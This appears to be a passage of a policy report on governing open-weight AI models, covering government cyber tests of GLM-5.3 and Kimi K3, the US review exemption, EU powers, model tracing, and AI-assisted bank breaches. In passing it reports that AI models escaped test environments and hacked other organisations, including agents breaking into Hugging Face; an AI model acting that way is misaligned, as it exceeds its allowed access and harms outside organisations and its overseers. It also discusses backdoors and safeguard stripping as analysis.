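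AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The tests are therefore useful even to a government that never intends to restrict a model. If officials expect open models to match a closed model's hacking ability in about four months, they can tell hospitals and power companies to fix their systems within three.

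AISI's simulated networks usefully supplement CAISI's shorter tasks, since a real attack requires many steps in the right order. But the July study did not cover biology or hijacking. CAISI's broader assessments are more helpful to a company deciding whether to use a model, and AISI's to people preparing for attacks by others.

Japan has begun publishing its own tests. On October 30, 2026, its AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploit code was more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 has more than twice its predecessor's exploit ability, Japan's AI safety body finds"). The weights had been public for about two months by then. At least two governments and two private companies had tested the model by the end of October, whereas outsiders can rarely examine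 a closed model so freely.

### The June order and the August exemption

Trump's June 2026 order created a voluntary review in which the government can examine advanced models in the 30 days before release. The work accelerated after Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview in April. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations, which made the work more urgent.

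Accounts differ on which open-weight models the White House exempted at its August 4 meeting with leading American companies. Bloomberg's report, which The Straits Times published as *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, presented the exemption as covering Chinese developers' open models, while Hess and Xinhua wrote that it covered American companies' open models.

The review most likely covers only closed models, which would make both accounts correct but incomplete. None of the three reports states that open models from either country remain in the review. After its opening line about Chinese rivals, the Bloomberg story refers simply to a decision to spare "open-weight models". It also calls the decision a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The framework is unpublished, so this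 account of the review's scope is still an inference. White House spokespeople had no immediate comment, according to NDTV Profit.

The exemption does not prevent CAISI from testing open models outside the review. CAISI published its GLM-5.3 assessment six weeks after the meeting. American companies could still submit an open model early under their separate agreements with CAISI.

The administration has not published its reasons, but there is a reasonable case for the exemption. Chinese developers have little incentive to join a voluntary American programme. If only American developers of open models took part, the review would add to their work while leaving the strongest open models untested. The administration also wants more American open models, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a conference that it was interested in supporting them. He warned that a regulatory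 regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of being completed. That argument is stronger against compulsory rules than against a voluntary test, which officials can update at any time.

NTIA's idea that tests of closed models show what open ones will soon do can also support the exemption. But such tests can give little warning, since Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 only ten days after the meeting. Tests of a closed model also show nothing about the refusals, hijacking problems or backdoors of a different company's open model.

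The main argument against the exemption is that it leaves out the models for which early testing is most valuable, because nobody can recall or repair them after release. The exemption also gives developers an incentive to publish their weights to avoid the review. This incentive is weak while the review is voluntary, but it would become much stronger if the government made the review compulsory only for closed models.

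The exemption makes little difference for Chinese models, because the US government was unlikely to receive them for testing anyway. American developers could decline to take part if testing were too burdensome, and those who agreed might find a problem while they could still fix it, so exempting their models is hard to defend.

The arrangement may change again. Some officials have considered restricting open models, a step that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other technology executives oppose. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has proposed an independent regulator that would give companies a large say in safety reviews, similar to the body through which American brokerage firms oversee themselves. The August reports do not make clear whether the regulator would become part of the June order's programme or whether it would cover open weights.

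### Before and after the weights

A test before release can still change what the developer releases. The developer might remove dangerous material from the training data and train again, offer the model only as a service, or delay the weights while others prepare. Anthropic similarly gave its closed model Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A developer of open models could also give defenders a head start before publishing the weights, but it would have to set a release date and accept that attackers would have the same model from then on.

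After a model's release, testers can warn businesses if it is insecure, show defenders which attacks to expect and inform decisions about the next release, but they cannot protect anyone from the copies already in circulation. They also have more freedom than before release, when they depend on whatever access the developer offers, because they can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and let other researchers repeat the work.

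Kimi K3 shows that the time between a model's release and the publication of its weights can be useful for government testing. Moonshot planned to publish the weights up to 11 days after releasing the model, and the British and American institutes reported their results on the seventh day. They did not need Moonshot to join the White House review. But a week was enough only for a limited set of cyber tests, and a worst-case study requires the weights. If the institutes had found something alarming, four days would have been very little time to persuade a company in Beijing to change its plans.

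### The European Commission's powers

The European Union relies less on voluntary cooperation. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Developers that refuse can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

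The EU AI Act also covers open models. It exempts them from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order. The largest Chinese training runs used about twice the EU threshold, so the Act could apply to some of the models that the White House review leaves out, provided their developers offer them in Europe.

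The Commission's right of access to a model's weights adds little once the weights are published, because anyone can download them. Its power to demand information is more valuable, because it can ask how a developer trained the model and what the developer's own safety tests found. CAISI can learn these things only if the developer chooses to share them.

The EU AI Act does not require the European Commission to approve a model before release. Developers must test models with systemic risk and reduce the risks themselves, and the Commission checks their work. It can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but withdrawing an open model would remove only the copies the developer controls.

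## Tracking use and harm after release

Government tests measure what an open model can do, but not who uses it or what harm follows. Capability is a poor guide to either, since hackers may ignore the model with the best test scores and choose one that is cheaper or easier to run. Heavy use is not evidence of harm, because a model that answers millions of customer questions may do less damage than one used by a single skilled criminal. Officials cannot weigh added risks against added benefits, as NTIA's test requires, without knowing how people use open models.

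### What outsiders can see

Because nobody can monitor all use of an open model, officials have to combine several partial sources.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Interest in a model and how it changes | What people do with the file, and copies they pass on |
| Traffic through hosting and routing services | How much work customers send to each model | Models that companies run on their own machines |
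| Derived models on public sites | Which models developers build on, and some harmful versions | Private versions, and public ones under a new name |
| Incident reports | Cases of actual harm | Attacks that nobody noticed, or that left no trace of the model |
| Intelligence | What foreign states and criminal groups are doing | Anything the agencies are not looking for |

Download counts are the easiest measure of use to obtain, but also the most likely to be misread. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month. The number of new users could be higher or lower, because one company may download the model every time it sets up a server, while another may download it once and use it to serve a million customers.

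Derived models show more about what people do with the weights. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest family of models on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. Some derived models are direct evidence of misuse. Casper and colleagues found that people had trained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered image generators had become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This evidence covers only the versions that people chose to share publicly.

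### The House investigation

In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began investigating why American companies use Chinese open models. They requested documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also reviewed the companies' internal evaluations, received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies and researchers. The committees published their report on November 20.

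Airbnb had put Alibaba's models into its customer support, Anysphere had built its main model on one from Moonshot, and DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The companies told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a short piece of text) when customers pay for access through a programming interface. The committees concluded that Chinese open models were already widely used across the economy, that much of this use was hard to track, and that no American open model competed at the price and performance customers wanted.

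The three companies help show why a business picks a Chinese model, but not how many businesses do, because the committees did not choose them at random. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* notes that Airbnb's chief executive had already praised Qwen as "fast and cheap". Anysphere had already confirmed that it used a Moonshot model.

For a wider view, the committees used data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of its token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, an article for the security publication Lawfare, Uren (2026) relays the committees' warning that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are. A company that runs a model on its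 own machines pays OpenRouter nothing and does not appear in its records.

Low prices also distort spending figures. Suppose 60 of every 100 tokens go to open models and 40 go to closed models that cost 30 times as much. The open models' share of spending is then

60 / (60 + 40 × 30) ≈ 4.8 per cent,

although they do most of the work.

OpenRouter's 60 per cent could also be too high as an estimate for the whole country. Its customers are people who want to compare and switch models. Large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic are missing from the data too, and their requests would all count towards closed models. The figure is good evidence that Chinese open models have many American users, but it does not measure their share of American AI use.

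An earlier figure from the committees is weaker evidence because its source was a post on the blogging site Medium. In their April letter to Anysphere, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote that Chinese models had reportedly gone from 1 per cent of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 per cent a year later.

The committees made twelve recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which AI is in use, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for tracing where models come from, a list of the AI components in a product, and systematic testing of Chinese models among the recommendations. Others would tighten chip controls, punish distillation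 and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for Chinese models. The committees also want a national programme for American open models, and bans on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

The bans would depend on better tracking, because an agency cannot remove a model from its contractors' software if neither the agency nor the contractors know it is there.

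### How Composer 2's base model became public

A company can easily release a product built on an open model without naming that model. On March 19, 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2, a programming model, in its product Cursor. The company said it had further trained "a base model" but did not name the base. Within hours, an independent developer examining Cursor's traffic found an internal label showing that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot had released in January. Anysphere confirmed this, and one of its founders called the omission "a miss".

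According to the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the CCP, Cursor had more than a million daily users and more than 50,000 business customers, and over half of the Fortune 500 had adopted it. A programming tool may have access to a customer's unpublished code, including its security features. Anysphere did not mention in its launch announcement that the model processing customers' code came from a company in Beijing.

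Building on Kimi K2.5 did not necessarily give Moonshot any of that code, because where the data goes depends on who operates the servers. The committees separately asked Anysphere to describe every route its customers' data takes and to give the location of every server that handles it.

The discovery depended on a label that Anysphere had left in place. If the company had renamed it, outsiders might still not know. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk". That reason concerns the models' origin and does not mean that anyone found a fault in Kimi K2.5.

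### Methods for tracing derived models

Researchers have three main ways to determine a model's origin without relying on a leftover label, and Casper and colleagues found serious gaps in all three.

The first is a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the model. Some watermarks depend on the software that turns the model's calculations into text, so anyone running the model can switch them off. Developers can also build a mark into the weights, but common changes, such as compressing the model, training it further or merging it with another, can make existing watermarks undetectable.

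In a second method, heritage inference, researchers statistically compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but a collection of *n* models contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so even 2,000 models require almost two million comparisons. Hugging Face may receive thousands of new models a day. Existing methods also work poorly on models with several parents, distilled models, and models whose origin someone has deliberately hidden.

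Officials could make the job much smaller by checking new uploads against only 20 powerful base models instead of building a complete family tree. With 1,000 new uploads a day, that would take 20,000 comparisons a day. They would still miss models that nobody uploads, such as Composer 2, which Anysphere sells access to while keeping the altered weights private. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that uses only a model's answers and might eventually help with such cases.

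Finally, a developer could produce a cryptographic proof of how it trained a model, for instance that it left out certain data. This would suit a developer who wants customers to trust its model, but it would not expose one who chooses to disclose nothing. The proofs also require far too much computation for today's largest models.

Developers do not appear to be filling these gaps. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open language models from 2025 and found no mention of any tracing method. The developers may have used such methods without reporting them, but a government cannot use a hidden mark it does not know about.

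A developer can also learn something about how people use a model by offering it as a service before publishing the weights. It can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans. But anyone with a criminal purpose has a good reason to wait for the weights.

### What an AI bill of materials would show

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into an AI product. It might name the base model and its version, the developer, every later round of training and who did it, the data, and the company that hosts the finished model. Guidance from the NSA and partner agencies already describes the AI supply chain in similar terms, covering training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*.

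With such a list, Composer 2's customers would have learned about Kimi K2.5 on the first day. If someone later found a flaw in a base model, a hospital or an agency could search its inventories for that model instead of asking every supplier. The list would have to stay current, since a supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing anything the customer sees.

An inventory would not show whether a model is safe, since it could correctly name a base model that contains a backdoor. It would also be only as reliable as the supplier who wrote it, because methods for checking a model's ancestry are still weak. If an American company trained its own model on answers from Kimi, the inventory could omit Kimi unless the rules specifically required companies to declare this kind of training, known as distillation.

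An inventory also would not help much with misuse. It covers companies that supply products to others, so it would miss a criminal using a private copy of a model. An AI bill of materials is therefore a sensible way to measure dependence on Chinese models, but officials would need other evidence to measure the harm from open models.

### Whether the committees identified a security risk

Uren called the House report "a bit handwavy" about the dangers to companies that adopt Chinese models. The committees argue that the risks are growing as the models improve, and that ordinary evaluations may fail to detect problems. Uren replied that this is probably true of any AI system and that companies should plan for it. He found that the companies in the report were already doing so. DoorDash, for example, treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, checks that model files have not changed,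 and uses overlapping safeguards.

The criticism is largely fair. A test could miss a hidden fault, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the fault exists. DoorDash's precautions also have limits. Checking a file shows only that nobody altered it after publication, so the file would pass even if the developer had put a backdoor in the original. Limiting what the model may do without approval is better protection because it works even if the fault stays hidden.

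The committees were more specific about misuse, writing that attackers could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But this danger has very little to do with which model Airbnb uses for customer support, because hackers could still download Zhipu's model even if every American company switched to American ones.

The committees' other main argument was that companies could become dependent on Chinese models. They compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies kept buying that equipment after Congress issued a warning in 2012, because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees said models are harder to find than radio equipment and can take months to replace. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a Chinese developer cannot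 take back weights that a company has already downloaded. Companies would depend on the developer mainly for new versions, which it could withhold or sell on worse terms.

Uren considered competition the bigger risk, with Chinese models winning because they are good enough and much cheaper. Adoption figures provide good evidence about that risk but little about security.

### The September advisory on distillation

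The committees also drew on *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a warning that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued together on September 8, 2026. It covers how Chinese developers build their models, not the companies that use them. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described this extraction as the core of the companies' development strategy.

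The agencies asked American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers so that those answers are less useful, and share what they find with one another. These measures could reveal which abilities a future open model is likely to have, but they cannot show who uses it once its weights are public.

The agencies wrote in the advisory that DeepSeek collected answers from GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain this discrepancy. It does not disprove the wider accusation, but it suggests that readers should not treat the list of copied models as exact.

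### The South Korean breaches

In late September and early October 2026, hackers stole customer data from several South Korean financial companies. Seven had reported leaks by October 5, including three of the country's largest banks, and the thefts affected more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The data included names, resident registration numbers, incomes and loan limits. The head of the financial regulator said there was no sign that the thieves had obtained data they could use directly to make payments.

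The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the American security firm CrowdStrike linked the attacks to ARTEX, an open-source tool from China that uses language models to automate security testing. The attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker, but could not confirm who it was.

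South Korean authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*, although one official called it "highly likely" that the attacker had used ARTEX. AI's involvement is therefore well supported, but how much it contributed is unclear.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee called the breaches "an early warning". They are a warning about open weights only if the open model made a difference, and there are several reasons to doubt that it did.

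The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) reports that ARTEX also works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the attacker did use at least one closed model. Closed models alone might have been enough for the whole attack. The attacker also avoided the banks' core networks and targeted less protected systems used by staff, contractors and loan agents, apparently using personal data leaked earlier. An ordinary hacker might have broken into some of these systems without AI.

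The speed of the attacks is the best evidence on the other side. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, said that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people without special skills hack with ease, but nobody has shown that this attacker lacked skill. The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group* reports that Logpresso, a Seoul security firm, found possible links to a Chinese group that carries out cyberattacks for hire, though the firm said these links did not prove who was responsible.

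Investigators should first use the attacker's records to establish whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's weights privately or paid for access through an online service. If it was a service, its operator could have intervened, and publishing the weights may have made no difference. The records might also show that the attacker tried closed models first and switched after they refused, which would be strong evidence that the lack of an operator mattered.

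Investigators could then measure the difference in a controlled test by running the same tool with different models against copies of ten vulnerable systems. Suppose the tool broke into seven with V4.1-Flash, six with an older open model, and three with a closed model whose safeguards were working, while conventional software with no language model broke into two. V4.1-Flash would account for four more break-ins than the closed model, but only one more than the older open model. Stopping its release would therefore have prevented very little, even though open models had made the attacks much more successful.

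Officials who monitor only the most capable open models can miss the one an attacker uses. In September, CAISI had named GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model to date, but the attacker mainly used a different one. Investigators know which models the attacker used only because records survived on a server, and a more careful attacker could have deleted those records.

ARTEX's developer has since stopped updating and publicly distributing the tool, citing its misuse, but people who already have copies can keep using them.

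## When a restriction would be justified

Even with good evidence about an open model, officials need a rule for deciding when a restriction is justified. NTIA never set out such a rule in one place. NTIA described the parts of one in different passages of its 2024 report, and together they make five conditions:

1. An indicator for a specific risk has crossed its threshold.
2. The added (marginal) risks of open weights substantially outweigh the added benefits.
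3. No measure further downstream would deal with the risk better.
4. The law permits the restriction.
5. Enough other countries restrict the same kinds of model for the measure to work.

NTIA was firmest about thresholds and the balance of risks and benefits. It was less strict about downstream measures, telling officials to consider them when choosing a response. For example, if open models make scam emails more convincing, better email filters protect people from emails written with any model, including models already released. NTIA's only statement about other countries was that the effectiveness of a restriction depends "in significant part on international alignment". Treating international alignment as a condition is an interpretation, but a fair one, because a restriction that doesn't work has drawbacks and no benefits.

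Meeting all five conditions would allow the government to restrict a model but not require it to. Restrictions vary in severity. The government could keep a model from the public, let the developer offer it only as an online service, give the weights only to approved people, or require hosting sites to remove them. NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before any of these, but it expected targeted restrictions to have smaller downsides than broad ones, so a narrow measure could be justified when a ban is not.

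NTIA set no numerical threshold for a restriction. It wrote in one passage that the risks must "sufficiently" outweigh the benefits and in another that they must do so "substantially". It also did not specify who would decide. Its worked example leaves the choice to "the government agency responsible for managing the risk scenario" without naming it.

Without an agreed threshold or decision-maker, the outcome has depended heavily on who held which job. The Commerce Department drafted rules to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarises reporting by Axios. A year later, changes of personnel at the White House and the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped supporters of restrictions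 regain influence.

### Acting on a forecast

Because restrictions work best before an open model has a dangerous capability, officials who wait for proof from the open model itself will usually be too late. They have to act on a forecast drawn from closed models. Such a forecast combines three claims:

- A closed model has a dangerous capability.
- An open model will soon have it too.
- People will use the open model to do serious harm that they could not otherwise have done.

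Suppose officials are 90 per cent sure of the first claim, 70 per cent sure of the second if the first is true, and 30 per cent sure of the third if both are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 19 per cent. Better tests of closed models would raise only the first figure, which is already the highest. The third figure is the hardest to estimate and matters most.

A forecast also depends heavily on the expected lag, as Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An official who assumed that open models were four months behind would have expected an equivalent open model in August, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3. An official who used CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro would have expected one in December.

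The government could also have acted too early. In June, Zhipu claimed that its previous model, GLM-5.2, matched Mythos in cybersecurity, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. Outside researchers found that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding flaws with additional prompting, but CAISI's July tests showed that it was far behind at turning flaws into working exploits. A threshold of "Mythos-level cyber ability" could therefore have been crossed in June or in August, depending on whether it referred to finding flaws or exploiting them.

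Officials also cannot tell from closed models which company will publish an open equivalent. A restriction based on a forecast therefore has to cover a class of models, defined by their abilities or training compute, for example, because the model that worries officials does not exist yet.

Officials cannot count on a chance to examine the model itself before its weights are public. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes how Zhipu first limited GLM-5.3 to trusted partners. Moonshot also briefly held back Kimi K3's weights, but both companies could release their next models' weights without such a delay.

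### False alarms and delays

A simple inequality can show what officials have to weigh when they act on a forecast:

p × H × e > k × C

Here *p* is the probability that publishing the weights would lead to serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *e* is the share of it that a restriction would prevent. *C* is the value of the benefits people would lose, and *k* is the margin by which the risks must exceed the benefits. NTIA's word "substantially" implies *k* is greater than 1.

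In a hypothetical case, the possible harm is 1,000 units, its probability is 10 per cent, and officials require a restriction's expected value to be more than three times the benefits lost. A restriction that prevented 80 per cent of the harm would have an expected value of 80 units. If the lost benefits were 20 units, the threshold would be 60 and the restriction would pass. If developers abroad published similar models anyway and the restriction prevented only 20 per cent of the harm, its expected value would drop to 20 units and it would fail. A short delay that also prevented 20 per cent of the harm might still pass if the lost benefits were only 5 units, because the threshold would then be 15.

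Nobody knows the real values in the inequality, but it helps explain why people disagree. Those who want early action tend to emphasise the size of the possible harm, and their opponents the lost benefits and the likelihood that someone else will publish an equivalent model.

The best recent evidence on the harm from restricting models too readily comes from closed models. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for people outside the United States, and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that an export restriction halted Anthropic's activities for two weeks before the company received limited permission to release Mythos 5. Meanwhile, anyone could still download GLM-5.2. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department cyber strategist,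 argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the restrictions were undermining American cybersecurity.

An incident the following month supports him. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, but the model's safeguards failed to identify the work as defensive. It then ran GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", its head of machine learning told CNBC, as reported in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. A ban on GLM-5.2 would have removed a tool that worked. A closed model with fewer safeguards for approved defenders might have worked too, but someone would have had to arrange access before the attack.

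False alarms are also hard to recognise. If the government blocks a harmless model, nobody learns that it would have been safe to release, and officials may conclude that the restriction worked.

The best argument for restricting a release is that a release is permanent, while even a brief delay gives people time to fix their systems. In Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40, according to Kumari. At that price, an attacker can afford to target people who have not yet installed the latest update. A delay of a few weeks would give many more of them time to install it.

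A delay would do much less for equipment that nobody updates. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that AI was exposing security problems "that have gone unaddressed for decades", and mentioned old systems and devices that their makers no longer support, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. A few weeks is too short to fix such problems. The case for early action is therefore strongest for a short delay that defenders will use, and weakest for an open-ended ban based on a forecast.

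### Capability-based and origin-based reasons

A capability-based reason for restricting a model concerns what anyone could do with it, regardless of who made it. Officials may also have origin-based reasons, which concern the developer. They may worry that the developer has hidden harmful behaviour in the model, or that American companies will come to depend on a rival state.

A restriction is based on a model's capability, rather than its origin, when the reason for it would still apply if an American company had published exactly the same model.

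| | Capability-based | Origin-based |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Tests with the safeguards removed, compared with what attackers already have | Hidden behaviour, the developer's ties to its government, and how hard the model would be to replace |
| Whom a restriction must reach | Everyone who might publish such a model | The users whom the government wants to protect |
| Effect once the weights are public | Small, since attackers keep their copies | Potentially large, since law-abiding users can stop using the model |
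| Need for other countries to join | High | Low |

NTIA designed its five conditions mainly for restrictions based on what a model can do. Timing is much less of a problem when a restriction is based on where the model comes from, because the government can still persuade or require an agency, a contractor or a power company to use a different model years after the release, and it does not have to keep the weights away from criminals.

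A restriction based on a model's country of origin still needs evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in its November report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that some new licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Both points are relevant evidence of a risk of dependence. A test showing that a model is good at hacking does not help establish that risk, because a company can depend just as heavily on a model that cannot hack.

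The evidence needed to justify a restriction should also depend on the user. A military contractor with a good alternative loses little by avoiding a model that might contain a backdoor, so suspicion may be enough. Barring every American company from using the model would cause much greater losses and should require better evidence.

Distillation gives officials another reason to act that fits neither category well. The complaint is about what the developer did, and the evidence is in account records and traffic logs, so the natural remedy is to penalize the developer. Banning the finished model would mostly punish its users, and a model trained on copied answers is no more dangerous than an equally capable one trained independently.

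The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* makes a similar distinction, arguing that regulators should focus on "conduct, not code". It also asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, or to a version that an American start-up had improved. Anysphere's Composer 2, which is built on a Moonshot model, is a real example of such a version. If officials fear a backdoor, they have reason to include Composer 2 in a ban, because further training might not remove the backdoor. If they fear that customers' code will go to Beijing, where the servers are matters more than where the weights came from.

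### Three cases

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 was strong overall when it came out in July 2026 and that, with 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. But the British and American tests showed that it was well behind the leading American models on cyber. NTIA's first condition requires a specific risk, and general ability is not one, so the capability-based case for restricting Kimi K3 fails that condition, at least for cyber. The tests did not cover biology, so they cannot rule out a danger there.

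The case for restricting K3 because it was Chinese was stronger, since many American companies were already using Chinese models and could come to depend on it. This could justify keeping K3 out of sensitive government systems, but not trying to stop its release, because the precaution would neither help nor harm people outside those systems.

GLM-5.3 is the best capability-based case for a restriction so far. If officials had set a threshold at Mythos Preview's level of exploit-building skill, GLM-5.3 would plausibly have crossed it, judging by Anthropic's tests.

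The other conditions are much harder to meet. GLM-5.3 also helps defenders, and Zhipu launched a service alongside it that uses the model to scan code for flaws. Nobody has shown that the added risks substantially outweigh such benefits. Downstream measures, such as fixing flaws faster, also protect people from attacks that use closed models or future open ones. The United States could not have stopped the release on its own. Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American suppliers may sell to listed companies, and it published the weights anyway.

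CAISI and Anthropic published their results only after the release. A restriction based on the model's capabilities could therefore have worked only if officials had acted on a forecast over the summer and persuaded China to cooperate. After the release, better defences were more useful than a restriction.

Suppose an American company had published a model as capable as GLM-5.3 at the beginning of August. The capability-based reason for restricting the model would have been exactly as strong, and the government would have had a much better chance of acting on that reason, because the company would have been subject to American courts and regulators. But a restriction would have delayed public access to that level of capability by only a few weeks, until GLM-5.3 appeared.

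If the American company published its model today, the added risk would be far smaller, because attackers can already download GLM-5.3. The release would also give American companies an alternative to Chinese suppliers. Officials could therefore have a reason to delay publication because of the model's capabilities and a reason to encourage it because the model is American.

Officials who would restrict GLM-5.3 but not an equally capable American model should admit that their reason is the model's origin, and should support it with evidence about origin. If they say the reason is hacking ability, they have to apply the same threshold to both models.

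### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument became public within days of K3's release on July 16, 2026. According to The Decoder, the Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House had been considering measures since 2025, including putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. A source close to the government described the actual policy as "slower and more durable" than a ban, relying on purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure.

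Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted something similar. He expected the government to create just enough legal uncertainty to make heavily regulated businesses avoid Chinese models. Too much uncertainty would stop large American cloud companies from offering the models, and start-ups would turn to less trustworthy hosts. This approach would let the government discourage the use of a model without formally banning it or meeting NTIA's conditions. A company may drop a useful model because of a vague warning, even though no one has shown that the model's risks outweigh its benefits.

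Officials also raised concerns about distillation. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies that stole American intellectual property. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3.

The White House reportedly preferred banning particular models to banning all Chinese ones, and gave national security as the reason. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which summarises a New York Times report, said this concern could prove valid in time but noted that even K3 was well behind in cyber capabilities. Selective bans would let officials judge each model on its own evidence. But officials can name a model only once it exists, so these bans are better suited to controlling who uses a model than to keeping a dangerous capability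 from spreading.

#### The letters against restrictions

Start-ups objected first, on July 22, when a group that included the investor Y Combinator wrote that losing access to foreign models would raise their costs while competitors abroad kept using those models. The group cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's own network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. That sample may not represent American start-ups in general, but it shows that a ban would affect real products.

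Two days later, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, signed a letter against "premature restrictions". They argued that open models spread the gains from AI more widely, and that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail without outsiders noticing. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed that same week, supports the second argument, but it does not show that open models are safe.

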